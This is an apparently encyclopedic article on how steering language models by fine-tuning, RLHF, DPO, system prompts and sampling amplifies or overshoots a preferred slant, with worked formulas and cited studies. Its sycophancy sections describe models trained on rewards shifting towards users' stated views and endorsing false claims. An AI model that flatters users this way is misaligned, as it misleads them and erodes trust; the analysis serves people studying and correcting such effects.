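# Bias amplification and over-optimisation when language models are steered toward a preferred slant

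## What it means for a model to match, amplify or overshoot

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words come next, which it learns to do from text that people wrote. Much of that text takes sides. Bias amplification occurs when the model's output leans the same way as the data it learned from, but more strongly. Over-optimisation is a related problem in training by reward. It occurs when a developer keeps raising a score that stands in for the real aim after the real aim has stopped improving or started to get worse. Both can arise when somebody steers a model, which means deliberately pushing its output towards a preferred slant. A slant is a consistent lean on a contested matter, such as a dispute between political parties or the merits of a social group.

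Suppose that 60% of the political text a model learned from leans one way and 40% leans the other. This is realistic, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a left–right imbalance in every training corpus it examined. If people ask the model a political question many times and 60% of its answers lean with the majority, the model matches its training text. If 80% do, it amplifies the lean. If all of them do, the minority view has disappeared from the output, even though 40% of the text expressed it.

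### A model's lean as a set of probabilities

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a language model as a language with a probability attached to every possible passage. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. A model's lean on a question is then the total probability of the answers that favour one side.

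A program still has to choose a word from those probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares random selection to throwing a dart at a line on which a word with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the length. If a model begins its reply with "Yes" at 60% and "No" at 40%, this method produces "Yes" about six times in ten. A program can instead take the most probable word every time, a rule known as greedy decoding, and the same model then always says "Yes". A model can therefore give the same answer every time without any distortion in what it learned. Aboulalaâ points out that if a word is the right continuation in 45% of similar contexts, writing it every time over-represents it.

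A single reply is very weak evidence of a model's lean, because it takes one side or the other whatever the probability of each. Measuring the lean requires either many replies to the same question or direct access to the probabilities.

### Where the push can come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. A developer can steer the model at this stage by choosing which documents to include and how often each appears. The training objective rewards a close fit to the frequencies in the text, so it tends to push the model towards matching them.

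A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by running the same next-word training on a much smaller set of example questions with good answers. A developer can steer the model at this stage by writing the examples so that, for instance, eight answers in ten take the preferred side. The share of the examples that takes each side may differ from the share in the web text used for pretraining.

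*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for the method, known as RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer steers the model by choosing the judges and telling them what to prefer. Unlike training text, a score contains no proportion of views for the model to copy. If answers on one side score slightly higher, training shifts probability towards them, and nothing in the scores makes it stop at 60% or 80%. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model almost always gives the answer most judges prefer, and minority answers vanish.

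Developers usually restrain this movement with a penalty on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the trained model and its starting model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. In the form that Lambert describes as most common, it grows especially fast when the trained model puts substantial probability on answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. It is a distance only in a loose sense, because swapping the two models changes its value. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a change must raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty. KL divergence covers every kind of change, so a high figure may mean that the model has become more partisan or only that it has become wordier.

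Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers but no separate reward model. It trains the language model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. The developer steers the model by choosing the pairs and by setting how strongly they pull it away from the starting model.

Other pushes leave the trained model unchanged. One is the system prompt, a block of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. These instructions can ask for a slant directly, or they can tell the model to stay out of subjective political questions, as *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes of prompts used by the AI company Anthropic. Anyone who can write the system prompt can push the model this way.

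Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text, while the model is writing. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes finding the direction in the activations that corresponds to a chosen concept, often by subtracting the activations for contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and adding that direction to the activations as the model writes. A multiplier sets the strength, and a negative multiplier suppresses the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that too low a strength leaves behaviour much as it was, while too high a strength damages the text. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one fixed strength can do too little on some inputs and too much on others.

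### Four baselines, and one output measured against each

Whether a model has gone too far depends on the baseline it is measured against. In an invented example, a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and its transport office runs a chatbot to answer residents' questions. In the model's pretraining text, 60% of the passages that take a side on such charges are favourable. The office fine-tuned the model on example answers, 80% of which are favourable. In a survey, 55% of residents are in favour. The office's system prompt instructs the model to favour the charge in nine answers out of ten. When an outside tester asks the chatbot a thousand times whether the charge is a good idea, 800 of the answers are favourable.

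**The training text.** Amplification is the failure measured against this baseline. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the automated marking of school tests, defines it as the gap between two groups of pupils in the model's predictions minus the gap in the training data. A positive result means the model amplified the disparity, a result near zero means it preserved it, and a negative result means it shrank or reversed it. For the city's chatbot, the same subtraction gives an amplification of 20 points against the web text (80% minus 60%) and zero, a perfect match, against the fine-tuning text. Anyone who says a model amplifies "its training data" therefore has to specify which data.

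When the baseline is **a human population**, the tester checks whether the model gives each answer as often as a particular group of real people does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the human figure is itself an estimate from a sample. This baseline also differs from the training text, because the people who write about road charges are not a fair sample of those who live with them. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) therefore compares models with each baseline separately. If the tester asked the chatbot to answer as a typical resident, 80% support in its answers would overstate residents' actual support of 55% by 25 points.

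The corresponding failure is exaggeration, where a simulated person or group shows a trait more strongly than the real one does. *CoMPosT* (2023) calls a simulation a caricature when it both picks out the features that distinguish its subject from others and exaggerates them. Picking out those features is harmless on its own, since a simulated taxi driver should differ from a simulated cyclist on road charges if real ones do. Exaggeration can also happen across a whole group, when the simulation gives nearly everyone the most common opinion. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls this "majority-default collapse" when the output concentrates on one option although the human reference gives the alternatives substantial weight. It treats a question as divided when no option has more than 60% of the human answers. The city's residents, at 55%, are therefore divided, and a chatbot that made every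 simulated resident a supporter would have collapsed.

A model matches the requested target when its output reaches the level asked for, and a change in the output is not enough to show this. The office asked for 90% and got 80%, an undershoot of 10 points; 97% would have been an overshoot. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscalibration, which is error along the line of the request, from side effects, which are changes in something nobody asked to change. If the city's answers also became stiffer and more formal, that would be a side effect, even if the slant matched the target exactly.

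**The true goal.** Suppose the transport office ultimately wants residents to understand the scheme, which it can check with a short quiz. It has several versions of the chatbot, ranging from 60% favourable to 80%, and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The score rises all the way to the 80% version, but quiz results are best at 70% and lower at 80%, because residents hear too little about who would pay. This decline in understanding as the reward score rises is over-optimisation, which comparisons with the other baselines would not reveal.

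Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, the more familiar fault in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores higher on new questions as well as old ones, but beyond a certain point the score was the wrong thing to raise.

The same 800 answers thus amplify the slant of the web text, match that of the fine-tuning text, overstate the residents' support, fall short of the instruction and go past the best setting for the office's real purpose. These findings are compatible because each compares the answers with a different reference point.

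### The user's own view as a push

Sycophancy is endorsing the user's stated or implied view when evidence or sound judgement does not support it. Unlike the other pushes, it comes from the user, so its direction changes from one user to the next. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes the difference in terms of two distributions, the model's answers across all users and its answers to a particular user who has expressed a view. The first can look faultless even when the second does not. Suppose half the chatbot's users say they support the charge and half say they oppose it. If supporters get a favourable answer every time and opponents get one 60% of the time, the overall rate is still 80%. That exactly matches the fine-tuning text but hides a 40-point difference between the two groups.

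The natural comparison is the model's answer to the same question when the user gives no opinion, or the opposite one. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual tests as varying a signal from the user and checking whether the model's judgement shifts with it. A shift alone is weak evidence of sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) require three things together: a cue from the user, a move towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, which covers factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and the mention of relevant alternatives. A chatbot should change its answer when a resident supplies a fact, such as that the night buses stop at eleven, but not when the resident merely repeats an objection more angrily. The third condition is hard to apply to politics because, where no answer is correct, a tester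 has to judge whether the reply dropped considerations that it would otherwise have included.

### Why a lean is not in itself an error

On some questions, a strong lean is correct. If every trial of such a charge had reduced traffic, a chatbot that said so only 60% of the time would be wrong the other 40%, whatever the web text contained. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly allows that concentrated output on matters of opinion can be entirely appropriate where the reference population strongly agrees.

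On contested questions, no position is free of any lean, so none can serve as the zero point. Fisher and colleagues argue that the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position, and that declining to take a side favours whichever side is already stronger. They also borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so some outputs can still be less slanted than others, and they conclude that developers can usefully approximate neutrality. Matching the web does not settle which baseline is right, because high probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase. A model that reproduces the web's 60% has copied the balance among people who publish on the web, so choosing a baseline partly means choosing whose balance ought to count.

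### Measuring the size of a lean

Many tests of steering record only whether the favourable share rose afterwards. A chatbot that moved from 60% to 61% passes such a test, and so does one that moved from 60% to 100%. Chang and colleagues object to coarse measures, such as yes-or-no scores and rankings, because they can give the same mark to very different outputs.

Their own measure divides the error by the size of the change requested. The office wanted the chatbot to move 30 points, from the web text's 60% to 90%. It stopped 10 points short, so its miscalibration is one third. An overshoot to 100% would also score one third, because the measure ignores the sign. A claim that a model went too far therefore needs the direction of the error as well as its size. It also needs a request that specifies how large a change is wanted, which people rarely give. Chang and colleagues had to adopt a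 convention in which "slightly" meant a change of less than a fifth of their scale and "much" meant a change of more than half.

The share of favourable answers is also an incomplete measure of a lean, because it leaves out intensity. Eight hundred favourable answers may be lukewarm or fervent, and a model can match a population's proportions exactly while expressing each opinion more strongly than the people who hold it. Side effects need a separate measure. Suppose that formality rose by 15 points out of 100 while the favourable share rose by 20. If these changes are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, the chatbot's total movement is the longest side, 25 points. By the measure that Chang and colleagues use, 15/25 of that movement, or 60%, was in a direction nobody had requested.

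## What the mathematics of training and sampling predicts

For each training method, one can calculate the proportions of different answers a model would give if the method worked perfectly. Next-word training would reproduce the proportions in its text. Training on rewards usually would not, and at the settings developers commonly use, it would produce answers far more one-sided than either the starting model or the people who rated the answers. The method used to draw text from the finished model can distort the proportions further, even if the model has learned the right ones exactly.

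### Sampling and temperature

Suppose a model has learned to open its reply to a question about a road charge with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. Most programs that draw text from a model have a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the program squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, so "Yes" gets 0.36/0.52, or 69%. At 0.25 it gets 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 100%, the same result as greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, so at 2 "Yes" falls to 55%.

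Temperature is applied to the probabilities of individual words, not of opinions, so a low setting does not always favour the majority view. Suppose favourable replies open with "Yes", "Certainly" or "Definitely", at 20% each, while every unfavourable reply opens with "No", at 40%. Greedy decoding then always produces "No", although favourable replies have 60% of the probability. At temperature 0.5, the favourable share drops to 43%.

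In a longer passage, the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that this can change which passages are most probable, whereas raising the probabilities of whole passages to the same power would preserve their ranking. Applying the temperature token by token also limits how far a high temperature can undo a lean. When Slocum and colleagues sampled two-sentence stories about a doctor from a model trained with DPO, a temperature of 1.4 increased variety but also produced many strings that were not words.

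### Why next-word training matches and reward alone does not

In next-word training, the model pays a penalty for each word equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. If 60% of the text has "Yes" at some point and 40% has "No", a model that gives "Yes" probability q pays on average

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.778 at q = 0.8, and it reaches its minimum of 0.673 at exactly q = 0.6. At q = 1 it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to a word that appears 40% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty, so the same holds there. Training on text is therefore expected to make the model match the frequencies in its data, and amplification from such training needs some further cause.

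Suppose the model is instead trained to maximise a reward, which is r₁ for the favourable answer and r₂ for the unfavourable one. If it gives the favourable answer with probability q, its average reward is q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂. This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who split 51% to 49% between two answers. An accurate reward model scores the more popular answer slightly higher, and a model trained only to maximise the score then gives that answer every time.

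### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. Here w is the KL weight, the number that multiplies the penalty. Xiao and colleagues write β for this weight, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for its reciprocal, so a large β means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the second.

Suppose the model starts at 60% favourable and raters prefer the favourable answer 70% of the time. The usual way to turn such choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the raters' odds. Here the odds are 7 to 3, so the gap is ln(7/3) = 0.847. With the unfavourable answer's reward set to zero, training maximises

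0.847q − w [q ln(q/0.6) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.4)].

The term in brackets is the KL divergence from the starting model. The expression has a single peak, where its slope is zero:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.847/w.

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the new odds as the starting odds, 1.5, multiplied by (7/3) to the power 1/w. The same reasoning works for any number of answers. Each answer's ideal probability is proportional to

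starting probability × exp(reward / w).

This formula is often called an exponential tilt because it shifts the starting distribution towards answers with higher rewards. Slocum and colleagues note that DPO has the same optimum. The table shows the share of favourable answers that the formula predicts for several starting models and groups of raters. In each pair of figures, the favourable share comes first.

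| KL weight w | Start 60/40, raters 70/30 | Start 50/50, raters 70/30 | Start 60/40, raters 50/50 | Start 60/40, raters 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 60.4% | 60% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 70% | 60% | 39.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.1% | 84.5% | 60% | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 60% | 0.03% |

At weight 1, the model starts at 60%, learns from raters at 70%, and ends at 77.8%, higher than both, because the formula multiplies the two leans instead of averaging them. An even start with a weight of 1 gives 70%, and Xiao and colleagues show that this is the condition for the standard method to match its raters. For a 60/40 start, a weight of about 1.92 also gives 70%, but a question on which raters split 80/20 would need a different weight.

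Overshoot is not inevitable. With an even start and a weight of 2, the model gives the majority answer 60.4% of the time, less often than the raters prefer it. But developers usually use weights of 0.01 to 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. At a weight of 0.1, an even start and an 80/20 preference produce the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight, because the formula depends only on reward divided by weight.

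Sampling temperature then changes the share that training has produced. A model that gives the favourable answer 77.8% of the time at temperature 1 gives it 92.5% of the time at temperature 0.5. Bringing a share of 99.99% back down to 70% would take a temperature above 10, far higher than the level at which Slocum and colleagues' stories became incoherent.

### Collapse as the correct solution

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, can concentrate its output on one or a few answers, a result called mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself often has a one-sided solution, so better optimisation only brings the model closer to collapse. The cause need not be too little data or an optimiser that stopped in a bad place. For example, if two answers start out equally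 likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal solution can make the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This happens when the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used.

The formula also gives the weight at which the starting model's more likely answer loses its lead. In the last column of the table, raters prefer the answer that starts out less likely. The two answers become equally likely when the reward gap equals the weight w times the logarithm of the starting odds, which here happens at w = 2.09. Below that weight, the answer raters prefer becomes the more likely one. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a crossover at a weight of 0.132 in a small simulation, and the more likely answer did change between weights of 0.15 and 0.10.

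Two answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at every weight, as the fourth column shows. Lowering the weight therefore does not make a view that the starting model rarely expressed more common relative to one that raters like equally.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by asking it for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already favoured. This confirms that training can destroy variety even when rewards are equal, but the results do not fit the formula closely. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original mixture of 1s and 2s, and a run that settles on 2 has reversed the starting model's preference. Chance is a likely cause. If the model samples more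 2s early on, training reinforces them, and the model then samples even more.

### Preference collapse and a penalty designed to match

The term preference collapse comes from Xiao and colleagues, who connect it to earlier evidence that models often put over 99% of their probability on one opinion. Collapse can occur even with a perfect reward model, so better ratings alone would not prevent it. The table's calculations assume perfect rewards and still reach 99.99%.

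Xiao and colleagues look most closely at the case where the starting model gives one answer far more often than the other. Suppose it gives the favourable answer 99% of the time, but raters prefer the unfavourable one 70 to 30. At weight 1, the trained model still gives the favourable answer 97.7% of the time, because the starting model's bias outweighs the preference of most raters.

They found such lopsided starts in practice when they had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of replies to the same prompts. Within a pair, the starting model usually gave almost all the probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, since every extra token multiplies a passage's probability by a number below one. If so, the finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because a view can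 be worded in thousands of ways, and one long wording can be very improbable even when the view is common.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any positive KL weight keeps an answer's probability above 0% if it started above 0%. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but this is true only in a narrow sense. At weight 0.1 in the worked example, the minority view appears in about one reply in 7,200.

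To remove the distortion, Xiao and colleagues looked for a term to add to the reward, in place of the KL penalty, that would make the optimum equal the raters' proportions. They called this term R(π), where π is an answer's probability. At the optimum, reward + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. For the proportions to match, each reward must also equal ln π plus a constant. Together, these conditions give a differential equation whose solution is R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. With this term, the favourable share in the worked example is 70%, whatever the starting model's share was.

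However, the starting model also keeps the text readable. When training was not tied to it, the new method raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a model, and at that level the output no longer resembled language. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the matching term only where the starting model's probability was above a threshold, and kept a KL penalty elsewhere.

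They tested this version on a public set of human preferences with 112,000 training examples. They measured how far the trained model's preference within a pair of replies was from the reward model's, using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

These are real improvements, but they leave a large mismatch. A model would score 1.57 if, on every prompt, it gave 100% probability to a reply to which the reward model gave only 21%. As a side effect, the average length of Llama-2-7B's replies rose from 108 tokens to 254. When Xiao and colleagues tried lower weights, they divided the rewards by the weight and treated the result as the preferences to match, so the target became sharper along with the model. The test is therefore much more informative about the starting model's influence than about the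 sharpening that low weights cause.

### Other repairs, and what they aim at

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but split the KL penalty into two parts. The first spreads probability over many answers, and the second keeps the text close to what the starting model would write. With a weight of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second, their formula gives 70.8% in the worked example, close to the raters' 70%. In their experiments on Mistral-7B, another small open model, settings between standard training and full proportionality gave the best results, because text quality fell as the spread increased.

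They also suggest why some overweighting of the majority can be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data they used, and much of that disagreement may be carelessness or chance. A 70/30 split could mean that 30% of people hold another view, or that everyone agrees but some raters chose the wrong response by mistake. Matching the split makes sense only in the first case, but the reward model cannot distinguish between the two.

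As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The method restores variety but does not aim to match how often raters prefer each answer, since it makes all answers above a quality threshold equally likely. If raters split 70/30 between two good answers, the model would split 50/50.

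*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that an answer earns less as it becomes more common. Ideally, the model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) sets rewards by comparing how often the model currently gives each kind of answer with a stated target, such as 70/30. Ordinary rewards don't specify a target proportion, so the developer has to choose one, and a program has to sort the replies into categories reliably.

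Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty is to blame for the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula supports the second account when the model collapses onto the raters' favourite, because raising the penalty's weight reduces the collapse and removing the penalty makes it complete. But the penalty also carries the starting model's lean into the result, which is the problem in the 99% example.

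The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it penalises the trained model heavily if any of them becomes very unlikely. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments in which reverse KL produced a single style of solution and forward KL produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that forward KL only changes the shape of the ideal result, which can still be one-sided.

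Their forward-KL formula suggests that both sides are partly right. In the worked example, at weight 0.1, it gives the favourable answer a probability of 95.6%. That still greatly exaggerates the raters' 70%, but the minority view appears about once in 23 replies rather than once in 7,200.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

The calculations so far assume that raters judge only the content of an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also like text because it is familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research that found people tend to prefer what they have seen before and to believe what is easy to read. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability, where α is the strength of the bias.

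Putting this reward into the exponential tilt raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/w, so any positive α sharpens the starting distribution, as a low temperature would. In the fourth column of the table, raters had no preference between the views and the model stayed at 60% at every weight. With α at 0.57, the more common view would rise to 65% at weight 1 and 94% at weight 0.1, even though no rater preferred the view itself.

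The value 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The team estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

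These data support the direction of the effect well, but its size does not transfer directly to the worked example because the estimate used probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Helpfulness ratings also have a different scale from rewards learned from comparisons. Equally correct answers can also differ in other ways. Typical text may be clearer, in which case part of the measured bias is sound judgement.

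If this account is right, the original variety may still be in the model. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12).

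### Which traits grow under pressure

A real model can give countless answers to a question, and each has many traits besides its slant. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of them. Take any trait that can be scored, such as agreement with the user, and score it on the starting model's answers. Then, at the optimum,

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with exp(reward / w) ÷ average of exp(reward / w).

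Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so the trait grows exactly when answers with more of it tend to get more weight in the exponential tilt. This can happen even if nobody wants the trait. For example, if raters like the slant and slanted replies are also longer, replies get longer too.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem takes a simpler form. Let p be the starting share of answers with the trait, m₁ the average of exp(reward / w) among them, m₀ the same average among the rest, and Z the average over all answers. The share then changes by

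p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the worked example at weight 1, p is 0.6, m₁ is 7/3 and m₀ is 1, so Z is 0.6 × 7/3 + 0.4 = 1.8. The change is 0.24 × 1.333/1.8 = 0.178, which raises p from 60% to 77.8%, the same figure as before.

Optimisation reduces the trait whenever m₁ is smaller than m₀. If raters prefer the unfavourable answer 70 to 30, m₁ is 3/7 and the favourable share falls from 60% to 39.1%. The same training can therefore suppress a slant as readily as amplify it.

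When the KL weight is large, comparing the average rewards of favourable and unfavourable answers is enough to predict which group's share will grow. When the weight is small, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose 60% of answers are favourable before training. Nine in ten of these receive a reward of 0 and the tenth, a rousing one, receives 3, while every unfavourable answer receives 0.5. The favourable answers have the lower average, 0.3. At weight 10 their share falls slightly, to 59.6%, but at weight 1 it rises to 72.6% because the rousing answers become much more common. A developer who tested only at weight 10 would wrongly expect the favourable share to fall at weight 1 too.

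The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly divided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model barely shifts if it is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. Suppose a model endorses some false claim 1% of the time, and the reward gap of 0.847 favours endorsing it. At weight 1 the rate rises only to 2.3%, but at weight 0.1 it rises to 98%, because m₁ has grown too much for the small factor to offset.

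Shapira and colleagues also analyse how raters' preference for agreement produces such reward gaps, test the predicted direction on real reward models, and derive a penalty to cancel the effect.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also apply a reward without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the program shows the user the highest scorer. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for this method. An answer's reward quantile, U, is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. The trait's average changes by

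N × covariance of the trait with U to the power N − 1.

As the number of attempts N grows, the selected answer is more likely to come from near the top of the ranking. If every favourable answer outranks every unfavourable one, the user sees an unfavourable answer only when all N attempts are unfavourable. If 60% of single attempts are favourable, the share of favourable answers users see rises to 84% with two attempts and 97.4% with four. If a favourable answer outranks an unfavourable one only 70% of the time, two attempts raise the share to 69.6%.

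Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward gap of 0.001 produces the same 84% as a gap of 10 if the ranking is the same. Very slight preferences in a reward model can therefore have large effects under selection, whereas in KL-penalised training a gap that is small relative to the penalty weight changes little.

The proof assumes that no two answers tie for the highest score. This is reasonable for long replies, but it fails for a model that can only reply "Yes" or "No", since two attempts will often be identical. For such a model with N = 2, the formula gives "Yes" a share of 88.8%, but counting the outcomes directly gives the correct figure, 84%.

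### What the proofs assume

Except for the best-of-N theorem, which describes the selection exactly, these results describe an ideal end point. Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the best one. Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimisation and a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. No real model meets these conditions. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question also changes its answers to others.

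Collapse can be worse than the formulas predict. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, the standard reverse-KL objective concentrates its output on answers very likely to earn the reward and leaves others out. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) reports that at low KL weights the reward dominates each training step. Diversity can then disappear during training even if the ideal distribution is diverse.

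Stopping training early reduces amplification. When the penalty for diverging from the starting model has a weight of zero, the formula predicts complete collapse onto the highest-scoring answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run with that weight, in which the divergence rose and then wandered, and describes the curve as healthy. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but point out that the training objective still has a biased optimum. Real reward models also contain errors because they learn from limited data. Strong optimisation tends to exploit those errors, and only experiments can measure the result.

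The weight on the KL penalty is not always fixed. According to the RLHF Book, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted the weight by up to 2% at each update to hold the divergence there. Such a target does little to preserve a minority view on any single question, because moving from 60% to 100% favourable replies adds only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, to the divergence on that question. If a model were allowed a total divergence of 1 for each reply, it could drop the minority view entirely and use only about half of that amount.

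## Training text compared with what models say

In theory, a model trained only to predict text should reproduce the proportions in that text. To test whether real models do, researchers measure the same slant in the training data and in the output, then compare the two. They developed this method on systems that label photographs before applying it to political text.

### The first measurements

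In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a system to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 66% of the cooks in the training photographs but 84% of the cooks in the system's labels for new ones. For each activity, the team took the gender with more training examples and measured how much its share rose or fell in the output. The share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, although fewer than half of them showed any amplification. The average increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender had at least 70% of the training examples. For a second system, which labelled objects, the average increase was 3.6 points.

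Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in this measure. Men were about 71% of the people in the object photographs but only 56% of those pictured with ovens. The measure still treated ovens as leaning male, because more than half of the people pictured with them were men. The trained system associated ovens with women even more strongly than the photographs did, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

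The measure also could not show where an error came from. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the output. The system could have been reporting too many keyboards in pictures of men, or labelling too many people with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked each possibility separately. The system reported keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%, so it was missing keyboards. But it labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when 70% were, so the fault was in how it labelled gender.

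Their own measure therefore fixes one label and looks at the other. *DPA* (2024) writes out the two directions as differences in conditional probability, where a hat marks the model's prediction, A is the group and T is the activity:

group to activity: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)

activity to group: P(Â | T) − P(A | T).

Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of photographs are painting. If a system labels 90% of the women as painting and gets every man right, the rate for women rises from 75% to 90% and the rate for men stays at 25%. Wang and Russakovsky average the changes across groups, counting a change as positive if it strengthens the existing lean, which gives 7.5 points. Subtracting the gap between women and men in the data from the gap in the output gives (90 − 25) − (75 − 25) = 15 points. Figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same formula.

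### Why labels can be more lopsided than the data

Much of this early amplification came from the step that turns probabilities into labels. If a system is 66% sure that each of a hundred blurred cooks is a woman, it labels all hundred as women, just as greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word. The object-labelling system labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were men. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its cut-off until the predicted share of men matched the real share, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021. A language model that samples its answers at temperature 1 has no such cut-off, so the cooking result gives little reason to expect the same amplification in its text.

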